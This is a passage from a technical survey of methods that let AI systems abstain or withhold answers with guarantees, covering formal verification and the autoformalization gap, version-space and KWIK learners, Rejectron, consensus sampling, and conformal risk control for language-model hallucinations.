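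The AWS system also compares less favourably with the judges than the headline figure suggests. With one translation, its selective risk was about the same as theirs and its coverage was slightly lower. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the risk by about two percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. However, the solver leaves rules and formulas that an auditor can inspect.

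These tests used policies that nobody had corrected after translation. In a case study with 62 test items on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only about a third of the items were new to the people making the corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on questions they haven't seen.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also returns findings without blocking anything, so customers have to program their own applications to release or withhold the answer.

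### A correct proof of the wrong statement

If the solver works correctly, the ten wrong approvals must come from mistakes in the translations or in the test's labels. Translation mistakes can also get past Lean. Suppose a translator writes the theorem about even numbers but lets k be any real number instead of an integer. The claim is then true of every pair of numbers, because every number is twice some real number (7 is twice 3.5). The kernel would correctly accept a proof, although the theorem is no longer about even numbers.

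The formalization gap is the difference between what a person meant and what the formula expresses. A sound checker can't close this gap because it examines only the formula. As Acar and Goldweber (2026) write in *Safe Autoformalization*, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". They cite a 2025 benchmark by Poiroux and colleagues in which automatic formalization of undergraduate mathematics was at most 45.1% accurate.

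Running the formula through a solver doesn't reliably expose a mistranslation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 translations of problems into logic by language models. In 260, the solver gave the same verdict as for a reference translation that wasn't equivalent. For example, a model can turn "greater than" into "less than" and still produce constraints that can be satisfied.

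Singh and colleagues measured how well various methods rank correct translations above these deceptive ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict scores 0.5 because it is the same for both. On a smaller set, translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original scored only 0.578. A language model trained to spot mismatches scored 0.961 on the full set. But the model's output is a confidence score, so using it to decide what to release brings back the threshold and the assumptions behind it.

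Acar and Goldweber try to avoid security rules that are loose enough to let violations through, and accept that some rules may be too strict and block harmless configurations. In their method, a language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them by strictness. The search starts from the strictest formula. At each step, a language model decides whether the extra cases that a looser formula permits would still satisfy the English rule, and the search stops if they would not.

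One rule requires logging on all "methods" (types of request) in a web service. Four of ten candidate formulas permitted a service with no methods, and three required at least one method with logging. A majority vote picks the looser reading, although the stricter one was intended. The new technique kept the strict formula and also produced a formula for the disputed case, which a system could turn into a question for the user.

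Acar and Goldweber tested 64 rules. For 44 of them, all candidates were equivalent, though they could all still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same misreading every time. On the other 20, majority vote chose a formula that was too loose five times, and asking a model to pick the most consistent candidate did so twice. Their own method never did, but with only 20 cases, a true rate of nearly 14% would also be compatible with that result. In a larger test of 152 statements, they confirmed three failures, but there may be more, because they inspected only the cases a model had flagged. The guarantee holds only if the language model never wrongly approves a looser formula, and of the 23 approvals that a solver could check, one was wrong.

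*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses linguistic analysis to derive possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. It can also abstain. Its soundness depends on the sentence really having every reading it derives, much as PRECISE depended on its lexicon and parser. Even then, if a sentence is ambiguous, it could certify a legitimate reading that the user didn't intend.

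People can also check the formula themselves, if they can understand it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests an access policy allows. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%. That result is also encouraging for Wu's confirmation step, although reviewers in a study probably read more carefully than a busy sales manager.

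### Checkers that establish less

Developers also use tests, output grammars and other models as gates. These establish different things.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is what the user meant |
| Solver with a translated policy | The translated answer follows from the translated rules | Both translations, and anything the policy has no variable for |
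| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Constrained decoding | The output has a permitted form | Whether its content is right |
| Second model as judge | The judge approved the answer | Whether the judge is right |

AWS illustrates the second row with a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The system may approve the claim if its policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

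A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Tests that cover every possible input are a sound check of the program's output, but covering every input is rarely feasible.

Constrained decoding blocks any next piece of text that would break a given grammar. It can guarantee the form of an answer, such as that a veterinary assistant always returns a number of milligrams. But it doesn't check whether the dose is right for the dog, so it would accept 50 mg whether the dog weighs 10 kg or 30 kg.

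A judge can assess almost anything, including whether an answer matches the request, but it may share the generator's mistakes. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) asked a language model whether programs met their specifications. The model gave a verdict on all 206 entries but produced nothing that anyone could check independently. By contrast, a sound verifier for Python proved only 2% of the programs correct, even after an AI agent had supplied the annotations it needed.

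## Learners that answer only when every remaining hypothesis agrees

The systems described so far need a person to write templates, a lexicon or a formal specification. A system that learns from examples can also have a boundary by construction, but only if its designers can name in advance a set of rules that includes the correct one.

### How agreement sets the boundary

Suppose a clinic gives a large tablet to dogs at or above a certain weight and a small tablet to lighter dogs. Nobody wrote the cut-off down, but it is a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 100. Each possible cut-off is a hypothesis, and the 100 cut-offs form the hypothesis class. The clinic's records show small tablets for dogs weighing up to 30 kg, large tablets for dogs weighing 50 kg or more, and no dogs in between.

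The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every example so far, here the cut-offs from 31 to 50. All 20 assign a small tablet to a 25 kg dog and a large one to a 60 kg dog, so the learner answers in both cases. For a 40 kg dog, the cut-offs from 31 to 40 assign a large tablet and those from 41 to 50 assign a small one, so the learner abstains. It also abstains for every other whole-number weight from 31 to 49.

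This learner never gives a wrong answer if the class contains the correct rule and the records contain no errors. The correct rule fits every record, so it stays in the version space, and any answer shared by all the remaining hypotheses is correct. The weights on which they disagree therefore include every weight that any rule in the version space gets wrong, and the learner can compute this outer bound without knowing which rule is correct.

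The number of abstentions is also limited if someone supplies the right answer after each one. The learner abstains only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each answer rules out at least one of them. The correct hypothesis is never ruled out, so a class of H hypotheses allows at most H − 1 abstentions. A learner with no records would reach this limit of 99 if the cut-off were 100 kg and the dogs arrived in order of weight, starting at 1 kg. If it could choose which weights to ask about, it could halve the version space each time and would need at most seven questions.

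Neither proof assumes exchangeability, so future dogs don't have to resemble past ones.

### Early versions of the rule

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". They also required that, with high probability, the program answers "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs, which rules out programs that always answer "I don't know".

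One of their examples is a simplified version of the American tax definition of a dependent, which combines conditions on financial support, income, age and college attendance. Such a definition may be too hard to learn at once, so a teacher splits it into steps. Each step joins two earlier conditions with "and" or "or", as in "under 19 or in college". The learner keeps every formula that fits the examples for a step. It uses an example in later steps only if, for each earlier step, all the kept formulas agree on it. The finished program can abstain on a rare case, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. It can also identify which step caused the abstention, so the teacher can provide more examples of that step.

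Rivest and Sloan relied on a teacher because people don't always know in advance which class a concept belongs to. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every formula of moderate size from examples alone. But a teacher who can split a concept into the right steps has already done much of the work of writing the rule, so the method is closer to Wu's templates than it first appears.

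*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave the idea its usual name, KWIK. In this framework, an adversary picks the correct rule from the class and then picks every input. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only when it says "I don't know". The number of times it does so must stay below a stated limit. The clinic's learner uses the method Li and colleagues call enumeration.

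They also describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there. With 10 patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that predicts only when all the remaining pairs agree abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons could abstain 1,024 times.

Even an infinite class can require only a few abstentions. If the task is to predict the distance to an unknown point on a map, three abstentions are enough, because three measurements from places not in a straight line fix the point. Noise makes learning slower. To estimate a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, the method of Li and colleagues uses (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, that is 738 tosses.

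Because a KWIK learner may not guess, it can abstain far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when certain conditions, out of a list of n, all hold. A learner that guesses "no" when it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

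### How much can a learner answer if it is never wrong?

The KWIK limit caps the number of abstentions but doesn't give the share of future inputs that the learner will answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this share for examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They first proved that no learner with a guarantee of zero errors can answer more inputs than the agreement rule does. A learner that answers an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagree could be wrong, because either hypothesis could be the correct one.

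They then proved a coverage bound for finite classes. After m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (1/m) × (0.693 × |F| + ln(1/δ)),

where |F| is the number of hypotheses, or the number of possible inputs if that is smaller. The table compares the examples needed under this bound with those needed under the standard bound for a learner that answers everything and may make mistakes. Both columns use 95% confidence.

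| Hypotheses in the class | Examples needed to answer 90% of inputs with no errors | Examples needed to answer all inputs with at most 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 720 | about 76 |
| 10,000 | about 69,000 | about 122 |
| 1,000,000 | about 6.9 million | about 168 |

The number of examples a learner needs to answer with certainty grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses in the class, while the number it needs to be mostly right grows only with the logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that some classes do require proportional growth for certainty. For instance, suppose exactly one of a million serial numbers belongs to a faulty device. Each sound device the learner sees rules out only one hypothesis, so until it finds the faulty one, it has to abstain on every device it hasn't seen. A learner that called every device sound would be wrong about only one in a million.

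For infinite hypothesis classes, coverage can be zero however many examples there are. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with two arcs that bulge towards each other, one made up of positive points and the other of negative points. Each hypothesis is a straight line that classes points on one side as positive and points on the other as negative. Because of the bulge, a line can always cut off a new point from the known points on its own arc and still keep the known positive and negative points apart. The lines that fit the examples therefore disagree about every new point, and the learner never answers.

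Coverage can be much higher on other data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The learner can also decide whether to abstain without listing infinitely many lines. It adds the new point to its examples, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checks each time whether a line can separate the positives from the negatives. If one can both times, it abstains.

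### When the class doesn't contain the correct rule

The assumption that the correct rule is in the class is called realizability. Suppose the clinic also gives small tablets to dogs above 80 kg, but its records include no dog that heavy. All the cut-offs from 31 to 50 assign a large tablet to a 90 kg dog, so the learner gives the wrong answer instead of abstaining.

A mistake in the records can do the same damage. If the true cut-off is 45 kg but one record wrongly shows a large tablet for a 35 kg dog, only the cut-offs from 31 to 35 kg remain. The learner then wrongly assigns large tablets to all dogs between 35 and 44 kg.

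Li and colleagues point out that an empty version space shows that the correct rule is outside the class. Under their protocol, however, the version space never becomes empty when the questions are yes-or-no. The learner sees the right answer only after it abstains, and it abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one hypothesis survives whichever answer is right. To detect this kind of error, the clinic would have to check some of the answers the learner gave. Checking the answer for a single 90 kg dog would be enough to empty the version space.

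In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the realizability assumption and aim for a weaker guarantee, that their learner matches the best hypothesis in the class wherever it answers. The share of inputs on which it abstains shrinks as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on how widely the good hypotheses disagree. But the best hypothesis may still be wrong. In the clinic, the best cut-off also gives large tablets to dogs above 80 kg, so a learner that matches it repeats the mistake. The exact method is also hard to compute, and Wiener and El-Yaniv tested an approximation instead.

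### Trading a few errors for coverage on arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) keeps realizability but drops the requirement of zero errors. It cites Kivinen's 1990 proof that Rivest and Sloan's definition requires exponentially many examples even for a class as simple as rectangles. With a small error rate allowed, the paper proves guarantees for much larger classes and for any test inputs, including inputs an adversary picked after studying the classifier.

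Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h that fits the training examples.
2. Find a rival classifier in the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever the two differ and return to step 2.
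4. Otherwise, stop and use h on everything that remains.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h can be wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. The correct rule fits the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than that, the correct rule would have been a rival in step 2. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, because every rival agrees with h on all of them, so it rarely abstains on new inputs of the same kind.

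The bound depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For single cut-offs, d is 1. With n training examples and n test inputs, define

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution, and its probability of answering wrongly on a future input from the test distribution is at most 2ε*. For d = 10, a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, these limits are 3.4% and 6.8%. With only 10,000 of each, the limit on errors is 57%, too high to be useful. Much of this need for data is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and abstentions can't shrink faster than √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where training and test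 inputs come from the same distribution, the error shrinks roughly as d/n.

The limit on errors applies to joint risk, the share of all test inputs that the algorithm answers wrongly. If it answered only 10% of the inputs, a limit of 6.8% would allow 68% of its answers to be wrong. No useful general limit on abstentions is possible here, because inputs that look nothing like the training examples may be impossible to label.

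The unlabelled inputs are essential. An adversary who finds one input that h gets wrong can submit thousands of slight variations of it. Each may look normal on its own, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious, and a system that judges each input separately can't detect the cluster. The method therefore suits a platform that reviews a day's uploads together better than a chatbot that has to reply at once.

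The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose the best rule is wrong on up to a share η of both the training and the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee to keep both its test error rate and its abstention rate on familiar inputs below √(η/8). If η is 2%, this floor is 5%, and more data doesn't lower it.

### Later work on computation and sequences

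Finding remaining hypotheses that disagree can be very slow, even for simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare abstaining on individual inputs with either answering the whole test set or rejecting all of it. They prove that an efficient algorithm for either task yields an efficient algorithm for the other if nothing is known about the training distribution. As a result, even for linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a learning problem that has been open for decades.

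Some methods avoid this problem. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient method for linear classifiers when the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fits a classifier by polynomial regression, then filters the test inputs to decide which to answer.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. The learner has an expert's demonstrations from one environment and recordings from another that show the situations the expert met but not what the expert did. These recordings could be dashcam footage from a new city without the steering commands. The learner follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the demonstrations and compares it at each step with a few other policies that also fit. It stops at the first disagreement.

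A symmetry argument explains why a few such "validators" are enough. Suppose 19 validators and one rival policy are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use, so the rival is strictly first at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to a random choice of validators that works against every rival consistent with the demonstrations, including the true expert. If costs are sparse, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, whereas it would grow with the square of the length if Rejectron were applied separately at each step.

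Their guarantee covers only the costs incurred before the learner stops. They imagine a car that pulls over safely in a blizzard, but a car that stops in the middle of a motorway would also satisfy the guarantee. They also show that if the expert's policy is outside the class, the guarantees weaken gradually with the size of the mismatch. This handles the realizability problem better than a guarantee that disappears, although someone still has to know how large the mismatch is.

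### Is there a suitable class for open-ended language?

*Reliable prediction*, a page on an AI alignment wiki, considers KWIK learning for a system that would predict how people answer questions and gather more training data wherever its predictions were likely to be unreliable. The guarantee of never being wrong would carry over only if the hypothesis class contained the true relationship between questions and people's answers.

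The class of all possible functions certainly contains the correct one. But for any question the system hasn't seen, that class includes two functions that agree on every earlier question and disagree on this one, so the system would abstain on every new question. A smaller class leaves room for useful coverage but may not contain the correct function. Nobody knows of a class for open-ended language that contains the correct function and is still small enough for useful coverage.

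There may be no single correct function to find, since many requests have several acceptable answers. People who label examples also sometimes disagree or make mistakes, and under the agreement rule a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the best hypothesis. Designers can tolerate some noise by keeping hypotheses that fit most of the examples, but they then lose the guarantee that the system is never wrong.

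*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) replaces realizability with the assumption that at least s out of k language models are safe, though no one needs to know which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then finds each model's probability of giving that answer, and releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it hasn't released an answer after R attempts, it abstains.

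If three models, at least two of which are safe, give an answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the algorithm divides the average of the two lowest (0.15) by the average of all three (0.2) and releases the answer 75% of the time. If only one model could have produced the answer, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the algorithm never releases it. In any one attempt, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so over R attempts it is at most R times that risk. If the safest models produce an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time on average, the risk over ten attempts is at most 1%.

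For language, this assumption is far easier to satisfy than realizability, because the models only have to be safe enough and none has to be perfect. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement across a class that contains the truth. If all three models learned the same false claim from the same web pages, they will all give it a high probability, and the algorithm will release it.

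## The case for a calibrated threshold on a finished model

With a calibrated threshold, the operator attaches a confidence score to each answer from a finished model and withholds answers that score too low. This requires only some example questions, often a few hundred, and someone who can mark the model's answers right or wrong. It doesn't require templates, a formal specification or a hypothesis class that contains the correct rule. The method works with any model, and nobody has to say in advance which questions the model can handle.

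The method also guarantees the error rate for the number of examples the operator has, however poor the score is. A poor score only makes the system decline more requests or leaves the operator with no usable threshold.

### From a score to a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a typical procedure:

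1. Run the model on every question in the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would release and how many of those are wrong.
3. From these counts, compute an upper bound on the error rate among released answers.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, pick the one that releases the most answers. If there are none, report that the target is unattainable.

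### Which score to use

The score's job is to rank right answers above wrong ones. Four kinds are common.

| Score | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer | Access to the probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Sample several more answers and count how many match the first | Several extra runs |
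| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and measure how spread out the groups are | Several extra runs and many comparisons |
| Probe on hidden states | Train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right | Access to the activations and labelled training answers |

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. If six answers mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. If all ten mean the same city, the entropy is zero, even if the answer is wrong.

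Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many errors of the second kind in a small Qwen model. Its semantic entropy was close to zero on a large share of trivia questions, including some it got wrong. A probe often rated these wrong answers as riskier than the right ones.

A standard measure of ranking quality is the chance that a score places a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the trivia questions, the probe scored higher than semantic entropy for the Qwen model (0.89 versus 0.84) but lower for a Ministral model (0.75 versus 0.82). Combining the two usually worked better than either alone.

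Token probability takes little compute but is a weak signal of reliability. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six scores on open models, and agreement between samples ranked best on seven of eight data sets. On two sets of factual questions it scored 0.82 and 0.81, against 0.60 and 0.59 for token likelihood. Semantic entropy was close to chance on both, but Kotte grouped answers by exact wording, so two phrasings of the same answer counted as a disagreement. Both studies used models that are fairly small by current standards, so the order may differ for larger ones.

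An operator can't tell from even a good ranking how many released answers are wrong, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Phillips and colleagues picked the loosest threshold whose observed error rate on the calibration set met the target. For a Ministral model answering biomedical questions, with entropy-based scores and strict targets, the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

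### What 59 right answers establish

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold in advance, and 59 answers in the calibration set pass it, all of them right. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If it were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of being misled can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more.

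The upper bound u is the error rate at which 59 answers would have exactly a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − u)^59 = 0.05 gives u = 4.95%. With 58 answers, the bound would be 5.03%, just too high.

This is the simplest case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If e of n released answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which the probability of e or fewer errors is δ, the risk the operator accepts that the true error rate exceeds the bound. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the operator needs 59 released answers if none is wrong, 93 if one is and 124 if two are. A threshold that releases a fifth of all answers therefore needs about 295 labelled examples, even if every released answer is correct.

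Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. For 59 answers without an error, the bound is 15.9%, and lowering it to 5% requires 600 error-free answers. The Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter here because it uses the exact binomial probabilities.

Both bounds assume the examples are independent. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable examples, but their proof uses independence, which is a stronger assumption.

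### Why trying many thresholds costs more

An operator usually doesn't know in advance which threshold to use. If they test 20 and keep whichever one passes, there are up to 20 chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

Dong and Shinnou correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, K. The chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is K × δ/K = δ. With 20 thresholds and δ = 5%, each test may fail only 0.25% of the time, so an operator needs 117 error-free answers instead of 59. The operator must also fix the thresholds before looking at the calibration results. But their printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and uses the full δ for each, so anyone who copies it loses the proof's guarantee.

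Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among the tests. The operator uses the full δ for each test, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. This procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

If testing starts at the strictest threshold, very few answers pass it, so the first test fails and the procedure stops. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, starts instead at a threshold that should release enough answers to make a certificate possible. He tested this on school mathematics problems with seven small models and 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The target was three-quarters of each model's normal error rate, at 90% confidence. This order raised average coverage from 5% to 16%, but most answers were still not released.

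Balaji also identifies a weakness in these procedures' guarantee. The 90% covers all possible calibration sets, including those for which the procedure returns no threshold and so can't be wrong. If it returns a threshold with probability P, the chance that a returned threshold misses the target can be as high as δ/P. In one of his simulations, the version that divides δ returned a threshold for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. The misses were mostly small, typically 4% to 12% above the target (5.2% to 5.6% for a target of 5%). Still, an operator should check how often a procedure returns a threshold before relying on one.

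### How conformal prediction uses ranks

Conformal methods use a different argument that requires only exchangeability. In split conformal prediction, each calibration example gets a number r, the lowest threshold that is safe for it. What counts as safe depends on the application. For a set of candidate answers, it means the set is large enough to include the right one.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and one new one. If they are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new example's r is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration value, so a threshold at that value is safe for the new example 90% of the time. For n examples and an error level α, the threshold is the kth-lowest value, where

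k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. At α = 5%, this requires at least 19 examples, because with fewer the formula asks for a place beyond the end of the list.

The argument needs no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), for example, describes a method meant to return a set of candidate answers that contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. But a set is an awkward reply from a chatbot, because the user still has to work out which answer is correct.

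### Conformal risk control and conformal abstention

Conformal risk control extends the idea from safe and unsafe thresholds to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. It chooses the lowest threshold λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

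If the operator already knew the new example's loss at every threshold, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. That choice treats all the examples alike, so the new one's expected loss would also be at most α. Because the operator doesn't know the new loss, the inequality uses the largest possible value, 1, which gives the term 1/(n + 1). This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

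*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models. The loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 if it abstains or is right. With 199 calibration examples and a target of 5%, the inequality becomes (wrong answers released + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05. The operator can therefore lower the threshold as long as the system releases at most nine wrong answers on the calibration examples.

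In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro produced an answer and ten more samples, then judged how many of the samples agreed with the answer. The method kept error rates within the chosen limits on two data sets. Where answers were often long, using agreement led to noticeably fewer abstentions than using token probability, because the probability of an answer depends heavily on its length. On short trivia answers, the two measures did about equally well.

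The guarantee depends on marking answers correctly. In a manual check of 100 long answers, a common measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes, while the best alternative, a language model used as a judge, made four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the error rate measured by this judge could be up to five percentage points below the true rate, so a certified rate of 5% could mean a true rate as high as 10%.

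### Removing claims instead of whole answers

A long answer usually mixes correct and incorrect claims, so withholding all of it because of one mistake also discards the correct ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits each answer into separate claims, scores them and removes those below a threshold.

Suppose an answer contains four claims, and the system scores each claim by counting how many of five further samples repeat it. The scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the claim that scored 2 is false. The lowest safe threshold for this answer is just above 2, which also removes the claim that scored 1, whether or not it is true. With 49 such answers and a target of 80%, the rank formula selects the 40th-lowest of their lowest safe thresholds. The system then applies this threshold to every new answer. With a probability of at least 80%, all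 the claims that remain in a new answer are correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 hand-labelled inputs from each of three data sets. Without filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper and his teaching. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth of the claims.

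An answer with no claims left counts as correct because it contains nothing false. A system could therefore meet an 80% target by removing every claim from half of its answers and leaving an error in 40% of the rest. Most of the biographies, however, lost about half of their claims rather than all of them.

Later work applies the idea to other kinds of text. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) adapts it to summaries. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to questions that require facts from several documents, with targets of 90% and 95%. It counts a claim as factual only if the evidence supports it, so an unverifiable claim is a failure. The experiment used only 60 questions, split into calibration and test sets in 100 different ways. Repeating the split shows how much the threshold varies but doesn't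 make up for the small number of questions.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also filters answers drawn from retrieved documents, but uses a language model, GPT-5 nano, for the labelling. This makes calibration much cheaper, though the guarantee then covers only what that model labels as factual.

### Guarantees that sound alike

Conformal abstention limits joint risk, not selective risk. If a system answers 200 of 1,000 requests and 50 of those answers are wrong, its joint risk is 5%, but its selective risk is 25%.

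Conformal risk control doesn't work directly for selective risk, because selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the opening example of ten answers, it was 14.3% with seven answers released and 25% with four. The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), proves that the method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

One way round this, described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but a brief peak in the loss can force the system to abstain much more. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable when one example is left out, and the second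 shows that this stability limits the risk. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee too if someone can show that the choice is stable.

Other methods target selective risk from the start. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did this for classifiers by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds to search. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that such a search may not find a threshold that meets the target, again because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two more recent methods for language models. COIN uses upper confidence bounds, much as Dong and Shinnou do. LEC turns the limit on selective risk into a condition on an average, which makes the threshold less cautious. At a target of 5%, for example, each wrong answer released could count as +0.95 and each right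 one as −0.05. The average must not be above zero, so there must be at least 19 right answers for every wrong one.

Guarantees also differ in how reliably they hold. The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a joint risk of 5% could mean 8% for half of the sets and 2% for the other half. An operator usually has only one calibration set and can't tell which kind it is. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, though some of that came from having only 25 test inputs each time.

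A high-probability guarantee instead limits the share of calibration sets that lead to a bad threshold, which requires a larger safety margin. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a formula for converting an average guarantee into a high-probability one. With 1,000 examples, an average joint risk of 5% becomes a joint risk of at most 8.8% with 95% confidence.

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
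|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Joint risk | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal factuality, Mohri and Hashimoto | Share of answers with a false claim, where empty answers count as correct | On average over calibration sets |
| Corrected confidence bounds, Dong and Shinnou | Selective risk | With probability 1 − δ |
| Fixed-order tests, Balaji | Selective risk | With probability 1 − δ |

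The methods' names don't reliably show which kind of guarantee they give. For example, Kotte calls his method conformal risk control, but it puts a high-probability limit on selective risk, so it belongs with the last two rows.

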